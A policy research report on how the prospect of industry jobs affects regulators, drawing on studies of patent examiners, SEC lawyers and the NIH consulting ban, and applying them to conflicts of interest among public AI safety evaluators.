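Here *y* is how much protection the examiner grants a firm's application, and *x* is how much the examiner wants to work there. The other two terms, *η* and *ε*, are what the examiner thinks the application deserves. Only *η* may be correlated with *x*. If *θ* is above zero, wanting a job leads to special treatment. The difficulty is that *x* and *η* can rise together. An examiner who sees excellent applications from one firm will grant more of them, and may also come to want a job there, without favouring the firm.

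The patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners can't choose easy ones from firms they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared decisions by the same examiner on different firms, which rules out the possibility that examiners who later leave are just more generous to everyone.

| Firm that filed the application | Chance of a patent | Citations to the patents granted |
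|---|---|---|
| Later hired the examiner | 8.5 to 11.9 points higher | 21–27% fewer |
| In the same ZIP code as the firm that did | 4.2 to 7.5 points higher | 6–8% fewer |
| Elsewhere in the same city | 1.0 to 3.4 points higher | 6–11% fewer |

Some of the smaller estimates in the lower two rows could be due to chance. The table includes those rows because examiners don't know in advance which firm will have a vacancy, so someone who hopes to move to Chicago has a reason to be agreeable to several firms there.

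The lower citation counts are hard to explain if these firms simply wrote better applications, because better inventions should be cited at least as often as others. Examiners also narrowed these firms' applications less. Examination adds an average of about 65 words to the shortest of a patent's main claims, and extra words usually limit what the patent covers. When the firm later hired the examiner, examination added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words, although errors in the claims data make this result less reliable.

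Two more tests separate the hope of a job from an honest good opinion of the firm. First, the examiners' extra generosity to future employers averaged 7.4 percentage points in years of weak private job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. An examiner's honest opinion of a firm shouldn't depend on the state of the economy, whereas the chance of a job there does. Second, examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their university, where they also tended to find work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office showed no such preference, so loyalty to the area doesn't explain it.

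These tests are good evidence that the prospect of a job biased examiners' decisions. Yet the same examiners generally did better work. Excluding patents they granted to future or prospective employers, their patents received 6–9% more citations than their colleagues' did. Tabakovic and Wollmann are reluctant to infer much from this average, but they think it should make regulators hesitate before restricting where examiners can work after they leave.

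### Credit analysts and bank examiners

Credit-rating analysts work for private agencies, but they also judge organisations that may later hire them. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann's summary, a 2016 study by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that analysts gave modestly higher ratings (by about 10% of a standard deviation) to firms they later joined. An earlier draft, which deHaan and colleagues cite, found that those analysts tended to be tough until their last year in the job.

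Elisabeth Kempf's 2020 study of analysts whom investment banks later hired is consistent with the patent results. In a 2015 draft she found a similar amount of favouritism, but she also found that the analysts who moved were more accurate overall.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) studied the flow of staff between banks and their regulators. Tabakovic and Wollmann list their study among those that compared states or periods and tended to find no evidence that industry had captured the examiners. Such comparisons can help show whether regulation as a whole weakens when more staff move, but they could easily miss an examiner who went easy on one bank and was strict with all the others.

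### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. deHaan et al. mainly asked whether departing lawyers were tougher than their colleagues across all their cases. Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether an examiner treated one firm better than another. Both studies may be right, because an official can be unusually good at the job, as the patent examiners seem to have been, and still favour a future employer.

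The jobs also differ in who can see the work, which could change how people behave. Favouritism is most tempting when only the person who benefits can see it. An SEC lawyer's name appears in the court records, and the charges and damages are usually public, so any law firm in the country can see a strong case. A patent examiner's name appears on the decision sent to the applicant's law firm, so the firm knows who made it. Few other people have a reason to read the decision, and years may pass before a lack of citations suggests that the patent was weak.

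How much discretion staff have also matters. Supervisors must review junior patent examiners' decisions, but they are busy and have targets to meet, so they approve most decisions with little scrutiny. SEC cases in the sample had 2.35 lawyers on average, so a lawyer who wanted to go easy on a defendant might have had to persuade a colleague.

Finally, patent firms and defence law firms benefit from different behaviour by the officials they might hire. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner grants its application, because the patent justifies its fee. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC benefits from a lenient SEC lawyer only in cases it is defending. In every other case, it learns more about a possible recruit from a tough prosecution than from a weak one.

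None of the studies changed one of these conditions while holding the others fixed, so this explanation is an interpretation of the results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) describes similar variety in the wider literature, with studies reaching different conclusions about different agencies. One of them raises the concern that the SEC's division heads may bring cultural biases from industry, which could happen even if they never wanted another job there. deHaan and colleagues looked for an effect of earlier industry jobs in a smaller set of 195 observations and found no systematic difference between trial lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. This is mildly reassuring about AISI's many recruits from AI companies, though trial lawyers don't set an agency's priorities.

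### An evaluator who may later work for the company

The following points about AI are inferences. Suppose a researcher at a public-interest body tests a company's new model and would like to work for that company in a few years.

An AI company probably wants to hire skilled people, and an evaluator can show skill very well by finding a serious flaw in the company's model. Like the SEC lawyers, an evaluator who hopes for a job may well do more thorough work because of it.

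But an evaluator can impress a company without informing the public. The company might most want to hire someone who finds a dangerous flaw, explains it clearly to its engineers, and then describes it mildly in the published report. That would make testing better but independent checking worse. The company would know exactly who had done what, while outsiders would see only the report, perhaps redacted, or nothing if the body has stopped publishing. The evaluator's situation is then much closer to the patent examiner's.

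Evaluators also decide which dangers to test for, how long to keep trying, and whether a worrying result is serious enough to mention, and these decisions are hard to police. A team that gives up after a week and a team that finds nothing after three months may both report that they found no way around the safeguards. Working in a team helps because colleagues can object, but it helps less if they all hope to work for the same company.

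Leniency toward every company is more likely in AI evaluation than in patent examination, because so few companies build frontier models. A patent examiner could favour a handful of law firms and still treat hundreds of others normally, but an AI evaluator's possible employers may include every company whose models they test. Recusal from work on one company wouldn't remove the motive, and comparing an evaluator's treatment of different companies might reveal no bias, because the evaluator was equally lenient with all of them.

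The patent results also suggest that any bias would be greatest when companies are hiring heavily, as AI companies are now. But a technical evaluator with offers from several companies has little need to please any one of them, while a less sought-after colleague may have more reason to avoid displeasing a potential employer.

Evaluators' favoritism toward future employers would be difficult to measure directly. Suppose evaluators normally cleared 63% of models but 71.5% of those from future employers, the same gap as the lowest estimate for patents. A simple comparison would need roughly 475 decisions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Frontier companies release far fewer models than that in a year. A public body could learn more by giving a second evaluator the same test results, with the company's name removed, and comparing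 the two conclusions. This would catch lenient conclusions but not tests that the first evaluator never ran.

### Government officials whom AI companies recruited

Several people who had worked in the US government moved to AI companies in 2026, but most of them worked on policy. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, joined OpenAI in July to lead Strategic Futures, a new team that works on the company's approach to AI policy and long-term governance, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. In February, Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, who had served in Donald Trump's first administration, to its board. The company had been expanding its lobbying in Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*.

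Such appointments may give companies more influence over government, but they take few researchers away from public-interest safety work. They are also poor evidence that hopes of a job affected anyone's earlier decisions. Anthropic was founded in 2021, the year Trump's first term ended, so the hope of a position there could hardly have influenced Liddell's decisions during that term.

In Che's terms, policy staff are more worrying than researchers. A company that hires a researcher mostly wants technical skill, which the researcher can build by doing the public job well. A company that hires a policy official may want technical skill too, but it may also want the official's government contacts. Policy officials can also have scarce technical knowledge. When Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, planned to leave in June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*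 (2026) described his exit as a further loss of technical expertise for the administration, wherever he went next.

The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns on this subject, has counted 98 senior Biden administration officials who went on to AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The count doesn't show what share of senior officials made such a move, and Meta and Amazon also employ many people whose work has nothing to do with frontier models. The group acknowledges that government cuts may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay. Officials who didn't expect to leave had less reason to seek a future employer's favor.

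Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, is the clearest exception to the policy pattern. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later led US government testing of AI models, and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports criticism that AI companies are hiring senior officials to influence regulation.

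In his first public statement as an OpenAI board member, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said he was joining because OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it rose to the occasion, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is some evidence that he didn't take the post to protect the company's reputation. It doesn't show how he judged models while he worked for the government, which would require comparing his judgments with those of evaluators who had no connection to OpenAI.

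His case involves a present conflict as well as a past one. In *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Raj describes him as still a technology adviser to the US government the day after he joined the board. If his advice concerns OpenAI or its competitors, it affects a company he already has a duty to, whatever job he hopes to have next.

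## Which rules on outside work and conflicts of interest have been tried, and what did they change?

In 2005, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned its staff from consulting for companies, the strictest rule with a track record. The ban reduced their ties to industry, and the agency's early figures showed no sign of the mass departures that many scientists had predicted. University rules mostly limit how many days staff can work elsewhere, which protects their research time but not their independence. Governments usually keep officials out of decisions where they have a conflict of interest, but this protects independence only if someone can identify those decisions. The evidence on the effects of these rules comes from medical research, not AI safety.

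### Paid consulting at the NIH

The NIH, the US government's medical research agency, runs its own laboratories and funds research elsewhere. Until 1995, its employees could spend at most 500 hours a year on outside work, earn at most $25,000 a year from it, and take no company stock as payment. That November the director, Harold Varmus, lifted all three limits in an internal memo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Merger* (2003). Bloom writes in *NIH consulting ban a matter of ethics* (2005) that Varmus wanted to recruit better scientists. A public AI body that allowed second jobs today would probably give the same reason.

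Varmus also narrowed the definition of a conflict. Before the memo, NIH staff were not allowed to consult for any company that collaborated with their laboratory. Afterward, the ban applied only to staff who took part in the collaboration themselves.

The newspaper's investigation in December 2003 revealed hundreds of payments to senior officials. A year later, it had counted at least 530 scientists who had taken fees, stock or stock options from biomedical companies within five years, according to CJR (2004), a journalism magazine.

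Stephen Katz, who directed the NIH's arthritis institute, received between $476,369 and $616,365 from companies over ten years. At least $170,000 came from Schering AG, a German drug maker. In 1999 a patient in a study by Katz's institute died of a complication from a treatment that used a Schering drug. Katz had signed a recusal promising to stay out of decisions affecting the company. He said he hadn't known Schering made the drug, and that his consulting had not influenced the institute.

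If Katz's account is accurate, he didn't know that his recusal applied, so it could not have worked. If he had known, he would have had to let someone else handle the response to a death in his own institute's study. The Los Angeles Times found that recusals sometimes limited the ability of institute and laboratory heads to do their public jobs.

Others seem to have ignored their recusals. Richard Eastman, the agency's top diabetes researcher, signed one and then took part in several decisions affecting the drug company that was paying him. In 1997 he also wrote to the Food and Drug Administration to defend a product, without saying in the letter that he consulted for its manufacturer. The NIH relied on an honour system to enforce recusals. Ruth Kirschstein, who had approved many of the consulting deals as deputy or acting director, thought the recusals had worked "extremely well".

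Outsiders could not easily check NIH employees' outside income. Of the 2,259 employees who earned enough that they would normally have had to report it publicly, only 127 did so. The agency had moved many of the others to pay plans with a lower minimum salary, which exempted them. A spokesman said the main purpose of these plans was to attract and retain the best scientists.

These cases prove that the safeguards could fail, but not that they usually did. A review found that the agency's own investigation had wrongly implicated more than half of about 100 scientists, and possibly as many as 80%, according to California Healthline's *NIH Improperly Implicated Many Scientists for Alleged Conflicts of Interests*. That leaves about 20 to 50 scientists in an agency of many thousands of people.

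### From limits to a ban

An advisory panel had recommended milder rules than a ban. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Curbs on Outside Deals at NIH Urged*, the panel's draft report proposed restoring the 500-hour limit, publicly disclosing all drug company payments and forbidding payment in stock. It would also have barred top officials from consulting for companies and required special scrutiny of anyone whose outside pay exceeded half of their yearly pay.

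Two of the scientists in the 2003 investigation show how the earnings test would have worked. Ronald Germain, deputy director of a large NIH laboratory, had received more than $1.4 million over 11 years, an average of at least $127,000 a year. This was about 71% of his 2003 salary, so he would have exceeded the limit. Katz averaged at most $62,000 a year, less than a third of his salary, so only the separate rule for top officials would have stopped him from consulting. A limit on earnings restricts the people with the most outside income, who may not have the most serious conflicts.

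In September 2004 the NIH said it would seek to stop paid consulting for drug and biotechnology companies for at least a year. Companies objected that this could make it harder to turn basic research into treatments, according to Agres's *NIH Proposes a One-Year Ban on Consulting*. On 1 February 2005, NIH director Elias Zerhouni announced a ban with no end date. Staff could not consult, even unpaid, for drug, biotechnology or medical device companies, or for research institutes that received NIH money, according to Science News' *NIH tightens its ethics rules*.

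According to MDedge's *NIH Tightens Ethics Rules for All Employees*, Zerhouni said a few employees had tainted the reputation of thousands who had done nothing wrong. Critics could have objected that the ban also applied to those thousands.

The NIH kept its consulting ban but softened some of the other rules after staff and the public commented on them. The February version would have forced key staff and their immediate families to sell their biomedical stock. Under the final rules of August 2005, about 200 senior employees and their families could keep up to $15,000 of stock in each company, according to Pallarito's *Ethics rules may hurt NIH staffing*.

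University researchers could receive NIH grants and still consult. They had to follow separate disclosure rules, as *The challenge for NIH ethics policies* explains. NIH scientists therefore had reason to complain that the ban put them at a disadvantage to academic colleagues doing similar work, sometimes with NIH money.

Ezekiel Emanuel, who headed the bioethics department at the NIH's hospital, accepted that the agency needed ethics rules but thought an absolute ban went "way beyond" preventing conflicts. He was on the executive committee of the NIH Assembly of Scientists, a staff group. The committee proposed banning consulting on products related to a scientist's own research and allowing the rest. Feder, in *Consulting by NIH scientists*, replied that this was remarkably similar to the rules in force for the eight years before the scandal.

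Feder's reply is a serious problem for the compromise but doesn't rule it out. The old rules failed while payments were secret and the agency relied on an honour system, and the agency could have changed both. Public disclosure and random checks might have made the narrower rule work, but the agency never tried them without the ban, so it isn't known whether they would have been enough.

### Did scientists leave?

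The NIH promised to measure the ban's effect on recruitment and retention. NIH (2006) describes a three-stage evaluation by an independent research firm, beginning with a survey of current staff. In later stages, the firm would question former staff and potential recruits.

In the first survey, nearly 40% of tenured and tenure-track scientists said they were looking for a job elsewhere, or considering it, because of the new restrictions. More than half of all respondents, who included non-scientists, expected the rules to hurt recruitment and retention. But 73% thought the rules would improve the agency's credibility with the public, and more than three-quarters expected the rules to help their own careers or have no effect on them.

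Zerhouni said that NIH scientists resigned and retired in 2005 at about the same rate as in previous years, according to Relias Media's *Scientists quitting NIH over conflict of interest rules*. The article's title claims more than this evidence supports.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose that 5 of every 100 scientists normally left each year. If 8 of the 40 who were considering a move left within a year in addition to the usual 5, departures would rise to 13, which the agency would almost certainly notice. If only one of the 40 left, departures would rise to 6, which could easily be chance. The 2005 figures also cover only a few months under the final rules, and a senior scientist can take longer to find a new laboratory. They don't show whether the people who left were unusually good, or how many good candidates never applied.

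A second survey, of 900 NIH research staff between October 2008 and January 2009, had a response rate of 70%. By then the ban had clearly cut scientists' ties to industry. Eighty per cent of respondents thought the rules were too restrictive and 77% thought they hindered the agency's mission, while 45% thought they had improved public trust. The survey covered only people still at NIH, so it missed anyone the ban had driven out. A belief that the mission has suffered is also weaker evidence than a fall in research output.

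Zerhouni kept the rules. According to California Healthline's *NIH Ethics Rules Affect Retention*, NIH said it would be the first to argue for changing them if its evaluation found objective evidence that they hurt recruitment or retention. The medical ethicist Arthur Caplan wanted NIH scientists to have a little more freedom right away, so that they were not "sent into a monastery".

How strong the case for the ban looks depends on whether one counts lost time or lost independence. Under the break-even rule for second posts, a public body should let someone spend one day in five at a company if it would otherwise have more than a 20% chance of losing them. The survey's 40% would exceed that threshold if everyone who considered leaving would go, but the steady resignation rate suggests that most would not. Katz said that he had consulted outside his normal NIH hours, and another official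 said that he had used vacation time. If so, the NIH was losing little time, and protecting independence was always the better argument for the ban.

The NIH result suggests that a public AI body could adopt a similar ban without a mass departure of staff. But AI companies now pay far more than public bodies do and are hiring heavily, so a threat to leave may be more serious at AISI than it was at the NIH.

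### One day a week at universities

Universities usually allow outside work but limit the time spent on it. Stanford's consulting policy allows full-time professors up to 13 days a quarter, and the University of California allows professors on nine-month appointments 39 days in the academic year. Both limits come to about one day a week. The NIH's old limit of 500 hours a year was similar, at just under ten hours a week.

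A limit on hours of outside work protects most of a professor's working time and lets the university keep people who want some company income. It does little for independence, because working fewer hours for a company doesn't reduce the conflict of interest.

The time limit also has gaps, because it applies to people working full-time for the university. A professor on leave can spend the whole week at a company. One who reduces their university post to 20% can spend four days a week there, as Yann LeCun did at Facebook, and a university can approve this without breaking any limit on consulting. Professors on nine-month appointments may also have much more freedom to work elsewhere during the summer.

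None of the research on output described earlier separately measures professors who consult within a one-day limit, so it can't show whether this consulting raises or lowers their output.

Staff at academic medical centres seem to mind these rules less than NIH scientists minded the ban. *A new survey to evaluate conflict of interest policies* found that about 85% of respondents were satisfied with the policies on disclosure, on protecting research subjects, and on industry support for speaking or consulting. Between 60% and 67% thought such policies helped reduce harm to patients or bias in teaching and research, while 34% to 37% thought they needlessly hindered work with industry. Fewer people answered the questions about the policies' effects, and the survey measured approval, not conduct. The results still suggest that researchers will accept quite a lot of regulation if they can keep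 working with companies.

### What binds government officials

US federal law deals with conflicts of interest mainly through recusal. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for officials to take a substantial part in a specific matter that affects their own finances or a company with which they are negotiating a job. An evaluator at CAISI who began job talks with OpenAI would therefore have to stop testing its models. The law does not cover an evaluator who only hopes for an offer, although studies of patent examiners suggest that such hope can affect decisions.

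Section 207 of the same title restricts what officials do after they leave government. They may not represent a company before the government on a specific dispute, contract or similar matter that they handled, and senior officials usually have to wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency. A researcher can still join the company straight away and do technical work. British rules on business appointments can delay a former civil servant's new job or attach conditions to it, such as a ban on lobbying, for up to two years.

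The United States can appoint temporary experts as "special government employees" for up to 130 days in a year, and they may keep outside jobs. Section 208 still applies to them, though agencies can grant waivers. A separate scheme lets American universities and some nonprofits, but not companies, second staff to federal agencies, where Section 208 also covers them.

The British government sometimes appoints advisers without a competition. The technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford became the prime minister's unpaid AI Opportunities Adviser this way in January 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). Most people who take an unpaid post need an income from somewhere else.

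### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Clifford also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science with public money. On 2 September 2026, Anthropic announced that he was joining the company. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that his job was to manage Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America, and that he planned to keep the ARIA chair. Anthropic said the two roles would not conflict, according to *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026).

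The government had already agreed to the arrangement. The science minister wrote in a letter to Parliament that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed the conflict (McDonald, 2026). The safeguards they settled on in August required Clifford to recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and barred anyone from using what he learned at ARIA to the company's advantage.

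Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, did not think this was enough. In a letter dated 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called Clifford's new job a global lobbying role. She saw a "clear conflict of interest" because ARIA invests public money in research, much of it involving AI. She asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, even by accident, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

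Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair two days later, having just completed his first full term. He said he didn't want his new job at Anthropic to distract from ARIA's work. He presented the decision as his own, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah thought it was the right decision but said that important questions remained (Jones, 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*).

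He agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The safeguards for those two months were stricter than the description of the August ones:

- Clifford had to stay out of decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that gave Anthropic a disproportionate benefit.
- ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic.
- Clifford could not use his position to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
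- ARIA had to report to the government every two weeks on any use of the safeguards.

The ban on partnerships protected ARIA from favouritism, but it would also have blocked a partnership that was good for British research. The recusal left the chair doing only part of the job, because decisions about AI are a large part of the work of an agency like ARIA. Katz's institute had the same problem. An organisation loses much more when recusal removes the person in charge than when it removes one reviewer from one decision.

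McDonald does not say in his letter when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. He covers the August safeguards in one sentence, so outsiders have little to judge them by. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the chair of a second parliamentary committee asked the government to publish its assessment and to say whether it would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies. McDonald said he was confident in the safeguards but had asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the process.

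The dispute was about whether anyone could trust ARIA's decisions while its chair, Clifford, worked for Anthropic, which might gain from them. The public record contains no evidence that he favoured the company, and his new job did not take any safety researcher's time away from public work.

### Zico Kolter and OpenAI

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. His case is different because OpenAI gave him the job of restraining the company. He chairs its Safety and Security Committee, which can hold back a model that it considers unsafe.

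In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business into a for-profit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation. Under OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Kolter stays on the foundation's board but not the corporation's, though he can attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer. On safety questions, the corporation's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.

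These safeguards protect Kolter's committee from OpenAI's investors. His university post may protect it further, since a professor who loses the board seat for blocking a profitable release still has a career. An OpenAI employee who did the same would risk their salary and shares. For this task, holding both posts is probably better than working full-time for the company.

The safeguards don't cover Kolter's decisions at Carnegie Mellon. A department head helps decide whom to hire and which research to support, and some of that research may be about OpenAI or depend on its money. The university would need its own recusal rule for those decisions, and someone other than Kolter to apply it. He also can't independently evaluate a model whose release his committee has allowed, however strict the committee was.

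### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded outside evaluators, who work inside a company without working for it. This arrangement lets a public-interest body learn some of what it would learn if its researcher took a second job at the company, without putting the researcher on the company's payroll.

METR's agreement with Anthropic, described earlier, is the clearest example so far. The evaluators remain METR staff, and METR takes no money from AI companies.

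Publication is the weaker part, because a company may redact findings, as METR says OpenAI did. A company may have good reasons to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but readers can't tell those redactions from ones that hide something embarrassing. One remedy would be to let evaluators publish a short statement, which the company could not edit, on whether the redactions changed their conclusions.

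The pledges also depend on staff being willing to talk to evaluators, which OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have discouraged.

Embedding also brings evaluators into daily contact with people who could hire them. METR could borrow the American rule on job negotiations and remove anyone who begins job talks with a company from METR's evaluation of that company. METR would lose some staff time, which is already scarce, and the rule would work only if people reported the talks promptly.

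### What each rule protects

The table compares the rules by their likely effect on the three things a public-interest body wants to keep. The entries are judgements, except where they draw on the NIH evidence.

| Rule | Research time | Independence | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on company work | Protects it | Ends current payments, but not hopes of a job | May drive people out; early NIH figures showed no rise in departures |
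| One day a week | Protects most of it, except during leave | Protects little | Helps keep people who want some company income |
| Public disclosure | No effect | Lets others judge the conflict, but doesn't remove it | Small cost |
| Recusal | Takes people off some of their public work | Works if they know when it applies and comply | Helps, because they can keep both roles |
| Selling shares | No effect | Removes one motive, but not fees or job hopes | Deters people with valuable shares |
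| Cooling-off period | No effect before departure | Makes favours to a future employer less rewarding | May delay exits, but may also deter recruits |
| Embedded evaluators | Protects it | Keeps pay separate, but the company controls access | Brings staff closer to company recruiters |

A requirement to sell shares is harder to meet in AI than it was at the NIH, because some company researchers' shares have grown so much in value. A public body that insisted on a sale before they start would deter many of the company researchers it most wants to hire, and people who own shares in a private company can't always find a permitted buyer. The public body could instead hire them for work that doesn't involve the company whose shares they own until they have sold. With so few frontier companies to test, that might exclude them from much of the job.

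A cooling-off period would be easier to accept if the public body paid for it. Paying a researcher on AISI's top salary of £145,000 to take six months of leave before joining a company they had evaluated would cost £72,500, plus pension and payroll taxes. Five such departures a year would cost about £360,000, or roughly 0.5% of the institute's £66 million budget. The researcher's skills would go a little out of date during the wait, and the institute would have to enforce it against companies in other countries. A shorter period might work nearly as well for people who ran tests but had no say in what the institute published.
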